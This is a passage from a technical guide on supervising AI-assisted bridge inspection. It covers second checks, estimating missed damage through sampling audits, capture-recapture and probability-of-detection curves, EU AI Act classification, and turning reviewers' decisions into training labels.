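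Earlier reports can also mislead. Radiologists call it *satisfaction of report* when a reader misses an abnormality by relying too much on someone else's earlier interpretation, and Sanquist and Harrison think this happened at Palisades. A second reader should therefore look at the new data first and then consult the earlier reports, including those before the most recent one.

The problem also occurred with drone images of the I-40 bridge over the Mississippi at Memphis. In May 2021, inspectors found a fracture in a main steel beam, and the authorities closed the bridge for almost three months. The Arkansas Department of Transportation later reported that drone video from May 2019 already showed the damage, but nobody had recognized it. The department dismissed the employee who had been responsible for the bridge's inspections in both 2019 and 2020. TxDOT's rule would have favoured a different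 team leader in 2020, who might have found the damage a year earlier.

### Whether a second person makes less effort

A second check can fail if each person relies on the other. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people make less effort in a group than alone. In one experiment that Bertović summarizes, people checked an automated system less often when they believed a partner was also monitoring it. The drop was smaller when they expected feedback on their own performance.

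Bertović tested whether the same thing happens when one inspector checks another's work. Most of her participants were NDT trainees, and the rest were trainers and researchers. They searched 20 ultrasonic images of copper canister parts for 37 indications and measured the size of each.

Her first experiment tested whether people perform differently when they expect someone else to check their work. Each of 29 participants did the task twice, once alone and once believing that a partner would repeat it afterwards. Their detection and sizing did not differ significantly between the two conditions. On average, they missed one indication and sized five or six incorrectly.

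Bertović suggests that the participants worked hard both times because they saw the task as a chance to learn, because it concerned nuclear safety, or because they thought a classmate would be their partner. The design may also have hidden an effect, since the same people did both versions of a short task with the same images and may have repeated what they did the first time.

In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report that they believed another inspector had written. It contained 13 errors: 3 missing indications, 8 wrong sizes and 2 false alarms. Bertović told some of the participants that the inspector had years of experience and told the others nothing about the inspector. She expected the first group to check less carefully, but again found no sign of this.

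The checkers improved the report. They found more of the indications, sized a larger share of them correctly and left fewer false alarms, although the average number of sizing errors stayed the same. Bertović attributes the improvement to *social compensation*, in which people work harder to make up for a weak partner. The report was so poor that the claim about the inspector's experience was hard to believe, and only five participants rated the inspector's performance above their own.

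The result is encouraging for supervisors who receive obviously bad reports, but it is little evidence of how well they check good ones, in which a missed crack is rare and nothing else looks wrong. Bertović had no group with a reliable first inspector, and she acknowledges that people might check a reliable inspector's work less carefully. In an earlier experiment that she cites, people checking transcripts made more errors when they believed that the other checker, human or computer, was reliable.

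The participants were also anonymous, whereas inspectors sign their reports. Bertović kept them anonymous because inspectors can behave unusually when they fear being evaluated. In an earlier study, experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally finish much faster, until the researchers assured them they would stay anonymous. Other research on group work finds that people loaf less when others can identify their contribution. Requiring a signature may therefore make a reviewer more careful even if the supervisor checks very little.

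Adding a supervisor may not solve the problem of automation bias. In a flight simulator experiment that Bertović cites, crews of two were no better than individuals at noticing faults that an automated aid had failed to indicate. A supervisor who opens the same photographs with the same boxes as the reviewer could overlook the same unmarked crack.

Inspectors often call a second check the "four-eyes principle". For some components in German nuclear plants, the rules require the owner and an authorized inspector to perform and evaluate manual ultrasonic tests independently. Practitioners in other industries told Bertović that the supervisor usually checks only the reporting sheet. She objects to calling this the four-eyes principle, because the second person can correct the first's errors only if both take an active part in the inspection. She recommends that the second inspector know nothing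 about the first one's results, including whether the first found a critical defect. She also recommends involving both in the decisions that follow and giving each of them feedback on their performance.

### What a supervisor should see before signing

A finished defect list contains only the findings the reviewer accepted. To look for missed defects, the supervisor also needs information that the software stores but the report usually leaves out.

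| What to show | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Rejected candidates, with reasons | Real damage that the reviewer dismissed |
| Photographs without any model findings, and a map of areas without photographs | Damage that the model missed and parts that nobody examined |
| Changes in severity since earlier inspections, and changes the reviewer made to the model's values | Unexplained improvements, slow deterioration and possible measurement errors |
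| Model version and confidence threshold, now and at the last inspection | Changes in the list that may come from the software |

The supervisor can't look at everything. At Merendree, rechecking the rejected candidates would take almost 4 hours. The software could put the most important ones first, such as those on main girders, those with high scores and those where an earlier report recorded damage. It could also show long runs of very quick rejections, which may mean the reviewer was tired.

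If the software shows the supervisor only photographs in which the model found no damage, the supervisor may expect to find none. Mixing in photographs of known damage, with all boxes hidden, would avoid this and show how much of the known damage the supervisor can find.

Bennetts found that inspectors often disagree about severity, so many small changes between reports will come from a change of inspector. A two-step drop in severity without a repair deserves more attention, as does a serious defect that has vanished from the list. An increase in the number of cracks may mean that the bridge is deteriorating or that the supplier lowered the model's threshold. Running the current model on the old photographs would help to distinguish the two.

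The sign-off record should state what the supervisor did, for example: "I rechecked all 66 findings and searched 100 photographs without boxes, but did not visit the bridge." The next inspector would learn much more from this than from a name and a date.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of systems classified as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

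In damage detection, a supervisor can use the power to override to correct false alarms and wrong measurements, but not to catch a crack that the model missed, since there is no output to override. The requirement to understand the system's limits is more relevant to missed cracks, because a supervisor who knows that a model often misses hairline cracks has a reason to order a search for them.

It is unclear whether the Act treats inspection software as high-risk. Its Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count detecting worn parts that may need maintenance as a safety function if neglecting that maintenance could directly endanger the structure and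 people. This seems to describe a crack detector, but the guidelines exclude predictive maintenance for roads when it is only one of several precautions, and a similar tool for gas pipelines when other safety systems work independently.

Under these examples, a model that marks photographs for an inspector who still searches the whole bridge would probably not be high-risk. A model is more likely to be high-risk if the owner relies on it to decide which parts need no inspection. According to the Commission, a supplier cannot avoid the classification simply by requiring human involvement, so a supervisor's signature alone would not exempt the model.

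The owner also has to be a "critical entity", an organization that an EU country has designated as essential. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large grid operator but not at a small one. Suppliers may not know which customers are critical entities, but a customer can require compliance in the contract without revealing its status. The draft excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production from this category. Software for railways and cableways may be high-risk under separate product rules.

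In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030. A public road authority could therefore have until 2030 if its software counts as high-risk, while a private grid operator that buys a new system in 2028 would have to comply at once.

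### Signing work that a model helped to produce

Professional rules already apply to engineers who sign reports, whatever software they use. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids them to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents not prepared under their direction and control. The American Society of Civil Engineers holds that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace an engineer's professional judgement.

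The National Society's ethics board has applied these principles to a hypothetical engineer who used AI to draft a report and to prepare design documents. The board accepted the use of AI for the report, which the engineer had checked thoroughly, but objected to sharing the client's confidential information with the software. It faulted the engineer for sealing the design documents after only a cursory review. They contained wrong dimensions and lacked required safety features.

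The case concerns design, where a careful reader can compare the drawings with the requirements and notice anything missing. The reader of a bridge report has no list of the damage it should contain, so an engineer can read every line without checking whether the report is complete. To have the inspection under their direction and control, engineers would have to decide, or at least approve, which surfaces the photographs must cover, which model and threshold the reviewer uses, and who searches the areas that the model leaves unmarked.

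## Estimating the damage that both model and reviewer missed

To estimate how much damage an inspection report leaves out, someone has to search where the model flagged nothing, test reviewers on damage the tester already knows about, or examine the structure itself.

### Why reviewing flags cannot measure recall

Suppose a drone takes 10,000 photographs of a bridge. The model flags 1,000 of them, and the reviewer confirms damage in 210 and rejects the rest. These decisions give a precision of 21%. Recall also depends on how many of the 9,000 unflagged photographs show damage, and nobody has looked at those.

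*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no analysis of the flagged items can determine how much damage was missed among the unflagged ones. Applied to the bridge, the argument is that a second bridge could have identical flagged photographs but damage in all 9,000 unflagged ones. The reviewer would make the same decisions on both bridges, so any calculation from those decisions would give the same answer. The decisions are therefore consistent with any number of missed damaged photographs from 0 to 9,000 and any recall from 2% to 100%, and a more careful reviewer would not narrow either range.

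### Auditing a random sample of unflagged photographs

The most direct way to estimate missed damage is to have a person search a random sample of the unflagged photographs. If 3 of 300 show damage, the rate is 1%, which suggests about 90 damaged photographs among all 9,000 unflagged ones. With 210 damaged photographs already found, estimated recall is 210 ÷ (210 + 90), or 70%.

The estimate is rough because the audit found only three damaged photographs. The standard exact method, Clopper–Pearson, includes every damage rate at which the audit would have at least a 2.5% chance of finding 3 or more damaged photographs and at least a 2.5% chance of finding 3 or fewer. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 260 missed photographs, so recall could be from 45% to 92%.

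If 1% of the unflagged photographs showed damage, a random sample of 300 would still have a 5% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 300 with no damage therefore does not rule out a damage rate of about 1%, or 90 missed photographs. The "rule of three" approximates the upper limit on the damage rate by dividing 3 by the sample size. The table uses sample sizes that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculated for 95% confidence.

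| Photographs searched, all undamaged | Damage rate still possible | Missed photographs still possible | Lowest recall still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 900 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% | 450 | 32% |
| 149 | 2% | 180 | 54% |
| 299 | 1% | 90 | 70% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 45 | 82% |

To show that recall is at least 95%, the owner would need to check about 2,000 photographs and find no missed damage, which would take almost 17 hours at 30 seconds each. Halving the number of misses the audit must rule out roughly doubles the number of photographs to check. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that choosing the photographs more cleverly can't, in general, avoid this growth. An owner can save time by auditing only the parts where a miss would be most dangerous. If 1,500 of the unflagged photographs show main girders, finding no damage in a sample of 299 of them would put the number of missed girder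 photographs at about 15 at most.

The recall estimate of 70% may still be too high, because the proofs assume that the auditor makes no mistakes. If the auditor recognizes only 70% of the damage, the 3 finds correspond to about 4.3 damaged photographs in the sample and 129 among the 9,000, so the recall estimate drops to 62%.

The reviewer may also have rejected real damage. Lawyers face the same problem when software selects documents for them to read. ACEDS, a professional association in that field, warns that sampling only the unreviewed documents can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and those they rejected. If 5% of the 790 rejected photographs show real damage, the final list lacks about 40 more. With both corrections, its recall is 55%.

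A flagged photograph can also contain unflagged damage, so the auditor should search some flagged photographs with the boxes hidden. Because drone photographs overlap, a defect found in an unflagged photograph may already be on the list from another angle. The auditor should compare each find with the list before counting it as a miss.

The owner has to choose the model and threshold before the audit. If the three misses lead the owner to lower the threshold or retrain the model, the owner needs a new random sample to test whether the change worked, because it was made in response to the original 300 photographs.

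### Comparing the model's list with a separate search

Owners who pay someone to search all the photographs without the model can use the overlap between that person's list and the model's to estimate how much damage both missed. The method is called *capture–recapture* because biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes its use in software development, where the estimated number of remaining defects helps a team decide whether to inspect a document again.

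Suppose the person finds 40 defects, the model finds 45 after a reviewer has removed its false alarms, and 30 are on both lists. The person found 30 of the model's 45 defects, or two-thirds. If the person also found two-thirds of all the damage, then 40 is two-thirds of the total:

40 × 45 ÷ 30 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 + 45 − 30 = 55 different defects, so about 5 of the estimated 60 are on neither. Allowing for chance, the total could be anywhere from 55 to about 66.

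The calculation assumes that the reviewer is as likely to find a defect the model missed as one it found. This is rarely true, because some defects, such as a faint crack in deep shadow, are hard for both to detect. The next table shows how the same two lists could come from a bridge with 75 defects, a third of them hard to see.

| Defects | Present | Found by the person | Found by the model | Found by both | Missed by both |
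|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 50 | 35 | 42 | 29 | 2 |
| Hard to see | 25 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| All | 75 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 20 |

The formula still gives an estimate of 60 defects in total, so the owner expects that 5 were missed, when in fact 20 were. Most of the overlap comes from the easy defects, which makes both searches look more thorough than they were. Estimating the hard defects separately would help in principle, but only one of them is on both lists, so the estimate would be too unreliable to be of much use.

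In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because software inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) describes adding inspectors as another common suggestion, but this can't help with damage that none of them can see.

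Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the person and the model both find a crack but record it under different names, it counts as two defects and the overlap shrinks. With three such mismatches, the formula gives about 67 defects instead of 60. False alarms left on either list also tend to raise the estimate. The software has to keep the two lists separate because the calculation needs the number of defects found by each searcher alone and by both, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains.

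The British photograph study by Nepomuceno and colleagues has enough data to try the formula on real bridges. Site inspectors found 196 defects and participants found 206 in photographs, with 153 on both lists. The formula therefore gives a total of 264, about 15 more than the 249 on the two lists together. The true number of misses is probably higher, because the photographs often documented damage already found, so the lists overlapped more than they would have if the searches had been independent.

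Capture–recapture therefore provides better evidence that many defects were missed than that few were. If carefully matched lists give an estimate of 30 missed defects, the owner has good reason to search again, but a random audit is still worthwhile when the estimate is 5.

### How detection depends on size

Recall combines damage of all sizes, although a reviewer may find nearly every long crack and few short ones. A *probability-of-detection curve*, or POD curve, gives the chance of detection at each size. To draw one, testers have people or software inspect many defects of known size, record a hit or a miss for each, and fit a smooth curve. A common formula is

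log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × log(*a*)

where *a* is the size of the defect and *p* is the chance of finding it. The testers choose *b*₀ and *b*₁ to fit the hits and misses best. The larger *b*₁ is, the faster detection improves with size.

NDT specialists often reduce the curve to one number, the defect size at which they are 95% confident that the probability of detection is at least 90%. *Experimental and numerical methodology to obtain the probability of detection* (Bato, Hor and colleagues, 2020) cites advice to use at least 60 defects for a reliable eddy-current curve. In a simpler method, inspectors look for 29 defects of one size. If the chance of finding each were only 90%, they would find all 29 less than 5% of the time, so finding them all is good evidence that the chance is higher.

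Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, tested 30 inspectors at Purdue University in Indiana. The inspectors used a lift to examine a frame that imitated a steel bridge. Its painted parts contained 70 known cracks between half an inch and 5⅜ inches long. The inspectors found 65% of the cracks on average, with individual results ranging from 31% to 86%. A crack had to be 1 inch long for a 50% chance of detection and 5½ inches long for a 90% chance.

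All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, one of which was 3¼ inches long. This would be practically impossible if each inspector had an independent 35% chance of missing any given crack. Yet 23 of the 30 found the shortest crack, which was half an inch long and at a rivet hole, so a crack's position mattered as well as its length. Cracks like the three that everyone missed make capture–recapture estimates too low, because they would be missing from every list.

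Owners can compare models with inspectors in the same way. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, tested a crack detector on 239 photographs from ordinary inspections. They compared its curve with the Purdue curve and with one that DNV GL, a company that publishes engineering standards, recommends for visual inspection. The formulas they published give these chances of detection:

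| Crack length | Model | Inspectors at Purdue | Inspectors, DNV GL curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 71% | 50% | 41% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% | 79% |

The model did better on short cracks, but its threshold was so low that it raised false alarms in about 20% of the photographs. Its chance of detecting a 50 mm crack rose with image resolution, from about 32% at 0.5 pixels per millimetre to 76% at 3 and 95% at 17. Kompanets and colleagues conclude that the model needs more than 3 pixels per millimetre to outperform inspectors, which means photographing the steel from less than 3 metres away with the camera they considered.

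The comparison probably overstates how well the model performs relative to the inspectors. Kompanets and colleagues knew the length of each crack because an inspector had found it and marked it on the steel, so the test contains no cracks that inspectors had overlooked. The marks are visible in the photographs and in some of the training images, so they may have helped the model. The Purdue inspectors had to search for unmarked cracks.

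An owner can use a probability-of-detection (POD) curve to estimate how much damage is missing from a list. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a 25 mm crack and the list contains 10 of them, about 20 probably exist. If the chance is 80% for 100 mm cracks and the list contains 8, about 10 probably exist. The list would then be missing about 12 cracks, 10 of them 25 mm long. But the curve has to come from similar surfaces and photographs, and from reviewers using the same model. A curve for the model alone doesn't account for the damage reviewers add or the damage they wrongly reject.

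### Planting known damage among ordinary work

People may search harder in a test than on an ordinary day. The instructions at Purdue said that any piece could have any type of crack, or several. The inspectors reported an average of 90 cracks each that were not there, ranging from 14 to 268. Some of these were only "possible" cracks that they wanted someone to check, but the numbers suggest that many inspectors expected to find a lot of damage. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the test setting may have affected what people wrote down.

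Inspectors probably expect cracks less on a real bridge than they did in the test. Most of the Purdue inspectors had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers, and someone who has never found one may not look as closely. The 65% may therefore be higher than inspectors achieve in everyday work, although the test did not include ordinary inspections for comparison. Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability* that inspectors in the nuclear industry have passed qualification tests and later missed flaws in real components.

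For a more realistic test, the owner can use the review software to add a few photographs of known damage to the ordinary queue. Reviewers should know that this happens but not when. Planted damage has to be rare, because reviewers who see it in every tenth photograph will learn to expect it. The software must also remove the planted findings before anyone signs the report.

To measure how well reviewers search outside the model's boxes, the owner should plant damage that the model does not flag. If reviewers find 14 of 20 such defects, the estimate for *s*, the share of unflagged damage they find by searching, is 70%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 88%. That interval is wide, so a useful estimate needs more than 20 defects and will take months to collect if planted damage is rare. The estimate may also be too high, because the owner can plant only damage that someone has already found, which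 is probably easier to see than the damage everyone missed.

Reviewers seldom learn what they missed, but they can be told when the damage was planted. Virkkunen and colleagues tested such feedback on nine inspectors taking a course for the highest level of NDT certification. The inspectors looked for cracks in ultrasonic images of a steel pipe weld. The researchers had recorded the signals of three real cracks, removed them from the images, and put them back in random places and at different strengths. Each test had 150 images, many without a crack.

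After every image, one group saw which cracks they had found, which they had missed and where they had raised false alarms. The other group practised without this feedback. The researchers excluded one person who had made 1,290 false alarms, which left four people in each group. Probability of detection (POD) results improved significantly in the feedback group, except for one person who found more small cracks but still missed some large ones.

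Virkkunen and colleagues call their evidence limited. Few people took part, and the feedback group completed three or four full tests each while the other group completed only one or two, so extra practice could explain part of the improvement. But the idea that feedback helps fits with the Purdue results, where more experienced inspectors were, if anything, slightly worse at finding cracks. Experience may not improve detection much if nobody tells inspectors what they missed.

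### What only a physical check can find

All these estimates cover only damage that shows in the images. Even an audit of every photograph would miss delamination below an intact surface.

Inspectors of the I-40 bridge at Memphis overlooked a crack until 2021. It began on the inside face of a hollow steel beam, where conventional inspection could not have revealed it, according to WREG, a local television station. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* reports that the cracking probably started soon after a weld repair in the 1970s and that ultrasonic testing in 1982 did not detect it. By 2016 the crack had reached the outside of the beam and was visible in a kayaker's photograph, according to UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022).

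A second search of good photographs could have caught the crack from 2016 onwards, but not before. While the bridge was closed, ultrasonic testing revealed hidden anomalies in several other welds, and a contractor added steel plates. Ultrasonic testing is not a perfect reference either, since it missed a crack in 1982.

Getting close to the structure also helps inspectors find visible damage. At Purdue, 11 of the inspectors first looked at the frame from the ground and found an average of 4% of the cracks, some of which were not visible from there. From the lift, inspectors found 65% of the cracks in painted steel. A hands-on inspection that misses about a third of the cracks is still a poor standard for calculating a model's recall. Sounding a deck for delamination has similar limits, since the teams in FHWA's survey disagreed widely about where the delamination was.

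To estimate hidden damage, owners need to have people inspect some randomly chosen places as well as suspicious ones. If an owner divides a deck into 500 panels, sounds 59 random ones and finds no delamination, up to 25 panels (5%) could still be delaminated. That figure would be higher if the crew missed delamination in the panels it sounded.

Repair records are a cheaper source, because a crew that cuts away damaged concrete can see the steel behind it. The crew can record how far the corrosion extends beyond the reviewer's outline and how much of each bar has rusted away. But crews mostly open up concrete where someone has already found damage, so their records are more useful for correcting the size of known defects than for counting unknown ones.

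If a crew repairs a defect that was not in the last report, the owner can check the photographs from that inspection. If the defect is visible in them, both the model and the reviewer missed it. If it isn't visible, it may have been hidden at the time or developed later, and the photographs alone can't show which.

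## Turning accepted, rejected and missed findings into training labels

Owners can train the next version of the model on a reviewer's decisions and any misses they discover later. Training requires photographs with *labels*, each giving the outline and class of one piece of damage. The training software usually treats everything outside the outlines as background, where the model should find nothing. If people have labelled only some of the damage, the model learns to treat the rest as background too. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) describes this problem for object detectors in general.

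Removing a rejected candidate's box therefore has much the same effect as labelling that spot undamaged. This is correct if the candidate was a spider web, but wrong if it was a real crack that the reviewer considered too small to report.

### What a rejection can mean

| Why the reviewer rejected the candidate | What to do with it in training |
|---|---|
| It is a shadow, joint, stain or spider web | Label it undamaged and keep it as a hard negative |
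| The damage is real but below the reporting limit | Label it as damage and record its size |
| It duplicates another candidate | Give it the same label as the other candidate, but count one defect |
| The damage is real but the class or outline is wrong | Label it as damage, with the correct class and outline |
| The photograph is too unclear | Leave the area out of training until someone has visited the site |

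A reviewer who rejects a finding as a duplicate has not judged whether it shows damage. If the candidate it duplicates is a real spall, so is this one. One label is enough if both boxes are in the same photograph, but each box needs its own label if they are in different photographs. Owners should still count the spall only once. *Dataset review of exposed reinforcement in concrete bridges* (Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen, 2026) found up to 21 nearly identical views of the same damage in one public collection, which makes the collection look more varied than it is.

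Training labels should cover only damage that a person can see in the image. If an inspector taps the concrete during a site visit and finds delamination that does not show in the photograph, the delamination belongs in the inspection report. Labelling it in the photograph would train the model to flag concrete that looks sound.

### Why false alarms make useful examples

A *hard negative* is an undamaged example that the model wrongly labelled as damage. It is more useful in training than a random image of clean concrete, which the model probably already classifies correctly. *Leak-Free Cross-Validated Stacking with Per-Architecture Calibration for Sand-Boil Segmentation in Earthen Levees* (2026) applies this idea to sand boils, places where water seeping under a levee carries soil to the surface. The developers ran an existing model on artificial images without sand boils, then trained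 their own model most often on the images where the existing one had wrongly detected sand boils.

A bridge owner gets hard negatives from ordinary reviews. In the steel-bridge photographs that Kompanets and colleagues tested, the most common false alarm was a dark line that looked like a crack. In *Multi-temporal crack segmentation in concrete structures using deep learning approaches* (2024), models mistook pencilled numbers, cables and small cavities on a concrete slab for cracks. *Training-Free Tunnel Defect Inspection and Engineering Interpretation* (2026) compared several methods on tunnel images with strong shadows, joints, stains, reflections or repetitive textures. All of them did noticeably worse on these images, and the best had an F1 of 0.66.

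Inspectors often write next to cracks, so a hard negative for handwriting has to outline only the writing. If the outline also included the crack, it would train the model to ignore the crack. Handwriting can also be given its own class. Kompanets, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Segmentation of Cracks in High-Resolution Images of Steel Bridges*, describe a model that sorted small pieces of photographs into cracks, handwriting and background. It recognized handwriting with 98% precision and 97% recall.

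Hard negatives mostly improve precision. *Breakout-picker* (2026) describes a model that finds where rock has broken away from a borehole wall. Training it on hard negatives mainly reduced false alarms and did not greatly change how it outlined real breakouts. It still produced some false alarms, which the developers attribute partly to taking all their negative examples from one dataset. Similarly, a model trained on a thousand images of spider webs from one bridge may still flag lichen on the next.

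Models that search for whatever a user types need negative examples too. *SAM3-LoRA* (2026) reports that a model trained only on requests for things present in the image still returned a crack when someone typed "car". To fix this, the developers added requests for every type of damage not labelled in the image, with "nothing" as the correct answer. This works only if the labels are complete. If a photograph of a leak also contains an unlabelled crack, training teaches the model to return nothing when a user requests cracks.

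### How a reporting limit can hide larger damage

Suppose an owner reports only cracks at least 0.2 mm wide, and reviewers reject anything narrower. If the rejected cracks are labelled as background, the model receives contradictory examples. With the same camera, a 0.1 mm crack photographed from 1 metre is as wide in pixels as a 0.3 mm crack photographed from 3 metres. The first would be labelled background and the second damage, although they can look almost identical. The model may then give low scores to thin cracks in general, including some the owner needs to know about.

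The width limit for reporting a crack can also depend on the component, since a crack that is harmless elsewhere may need reporting in prestressed concrete. A close-up photo often does not show whether the concrete is prestressed. It is therefore better to train the model to find all visible cracks and have other software apply the limit afterwards, based on each crack's measured width and component. The owner can then change the limit without retraining the model, and can track small cracks as they grow.

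In the closest test on bridges, Bartczak and colleagues trained one set of models on 8,808 labelled examples of exposed reinforcement and another on only the 3,427 larger ones, whose boxes measured more than 150 pixels on the shorter side. They measured F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. On drone photographs of 18 bridges, where the damage is mostly small, the best F2 was 0.505 with all the labels and 0.076 lower with only the larger ones.

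On a public collection where damage fills more of each picture, leaving out the small examples raised F2 by 0.133. An owner who tested only on close-ups could therefore conclude that small damage was not worth labelling. However, the second set of models was also trained on fewer photographs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of treating small damage as background. Damage that is small in a photograph is also not necessarily minor. Bartczak and colleagues recommend written rules for labelling very small or distant damage.

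### Turning misses into labels

When the model misses damage, there is no candidate finding to accept or correct, so someone has to draw the outline. Whoever found the damage should mark its location, whether they are a reviewer, an auditor, a later inspector or a member of a repair crew. Someone who knows the labelling rules can then outline it in the photographs, and a second person can check that it is visible there.

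Even well-known image collections leave many objects unlabelled. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four collections of everyday objects and street scenes. Missing objects, many of them small, were the most common error, while wrong classes were rare. Relabelling increased the number of labelled objects in one collection, COCO, by 40%. The annotators worked in three rounds, each time looking at the existing labels and adding missing ones. Experts then found that 4% to 12% of visible objects, depending on the collection, still had no label.

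Public bridge collections have similar gaps. Bartczak and colleagues checked 446 photographs of exposed reinforcement from the CODEBRIM collection and kept 311. They found unlabelled bars, overlapping boxes around the same damage, and a crack labelled as exposed reinforcement.

Reviewers who add a label should look for the same damage in other photographs. If a missed spall is visible in six drone photographs and someone labels it in only one, the other five still train the model to ignore it. Software that traces boxes onto a 3D model, as at Merendree, could also do the reverse, using the spall's position on the model to locate it in every photograph that should show it. A person would still have to check each photograph, because a pier could block the view.

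The same search should cover earlier inspections. If photographs from two years ago show the spall, they need a label too. If an older photograph clearly shows sound concrete at that spot, it is a useful undamaged example, with the same joints and stains but no spall. A blurred photograph can't show whether the concrete was sound, so it should stay out of training until someone finds better evidence.

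### How wrong acceptances enter the data

Suppose a model flags 1,000 places and 200 of them are real damage. A reviewer accepts 95% of the real damage and 10% of the false alarms.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real damage | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| False alarms | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The reviewer makes the right decision 91% of the time, yet 80 of the 270 accepted labels, or 30%, are wrong. The model raises four false alarms for every real defect it finds, so accepting even a small share of the false alarms adds many wrong labels. Only 10 of the 730 rejections are wrong, but those 10 are 5% of the real damage the model found.

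Accepting fewer false alarms would reduce wrong labels much more than recognizing the last few real defects. If the reviewer accepted 5% of the false alarms instead of 10%, the share of wrong labels would drop from 30% to 17%. If the reviewer accepted all 200 real defects but still accepted 10% of the false alarms, the share would drop only to 29%.

The problem is worse when damage is rarer. At Merendree, the reviewer kept 66 of 1,813 candidates. If the reviewer wrongly accepted 1% of the false alarms, about 18 of those 66 findings would be false. The rate can't have been as high as 10%, because the reviewer would then have kept more than 66 candidates.

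When a reviewer accepts a false alarm, the resulting label error is not random, because the model and the reviewer made the same mistake. If both tend to mistake the same kind of shadow for a crack, collecting more reviewed photographs adds more wrong labels of the same kind. The retrained model will then give such shadows higher confidence scores, which may persuade the next reviewer to accept them.

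### An experiment on correcting suggested labels

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes a randomized experiment in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. The 2,784 participants were recruited in the United States through an online platform for paid tasks. Each saw ten tables from company reports, with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

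They randomly varied three conditions:

- Participants who marked a figure as wrong either had to type the correct one or did not.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored everyone on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Participants who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong suggestions but rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

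The kind of mistake reviewers make affects the quality of the training data. In the invented example, the 80 wrongly accepted false alarms make up 30% of the damage labels, whereas 80 wrong rejections would make up only about a tenth of the undamaged labels. An owner's damage labels could therefore get worse even if reviewers' overall accuracy stayed the same.

Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed an earlier survey, those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more errors and were less accurate. People caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Bridge reviewers might likewise notice a box around a spider web more often than a class that is wrong under the owner's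 coding rules.

The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it didn't measure how many errors people would have made on their own. The participants also weren't experts, and Ziadeh and Knoche found weaker evidence of automation bias among experts doing familiar work. Still, extra effort could plausibly have the same effect on a reviewer who can accept a candidate with one key but has to redraw its outline to correct it.

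Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones marked wrong. A bridge reviewer could press a key for "real damage, wrong outline" and leave someone else to redraw it. Measurements that affect safety would still need correcting before sign-off, but most outlines could wait until someone prepares the training data.

### Checking labels before training

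The simplest check is to have a second person label a random sample without seeing the first person's decisions. If 30 of 100 accepted labels turn out to be wrong, the error rate among all accepted labels is probably between 21% and 40%. The sample should also include rejected candidates and unflagged places, so that the second person does not expect damage everywhere.

The software should also hide the suggested class. Penquitt and colleagues compared the labels people gave with and without seeing a suggested class. The suggestion clearly influenced people's labels in some datasets but had little or no effect in one dataset of street scenes. An owner could run the same comparison on a few hundred bridge photographs.

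A second person could also check all 270 accepted labels from the invented example. If this person is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, the two will disagree about roughly 82 labels. An expert who settles these correctly leaves 190 correct damage labels and 8 wrong ones, which reduces the error rate from 30% to 4%. But if both people mistake the same shadows for damage and the second accepts half of the 80 false alarms, the expert never sees those 40 wrong labels because the first two people agree on them, and the error rate falls only to 17%.

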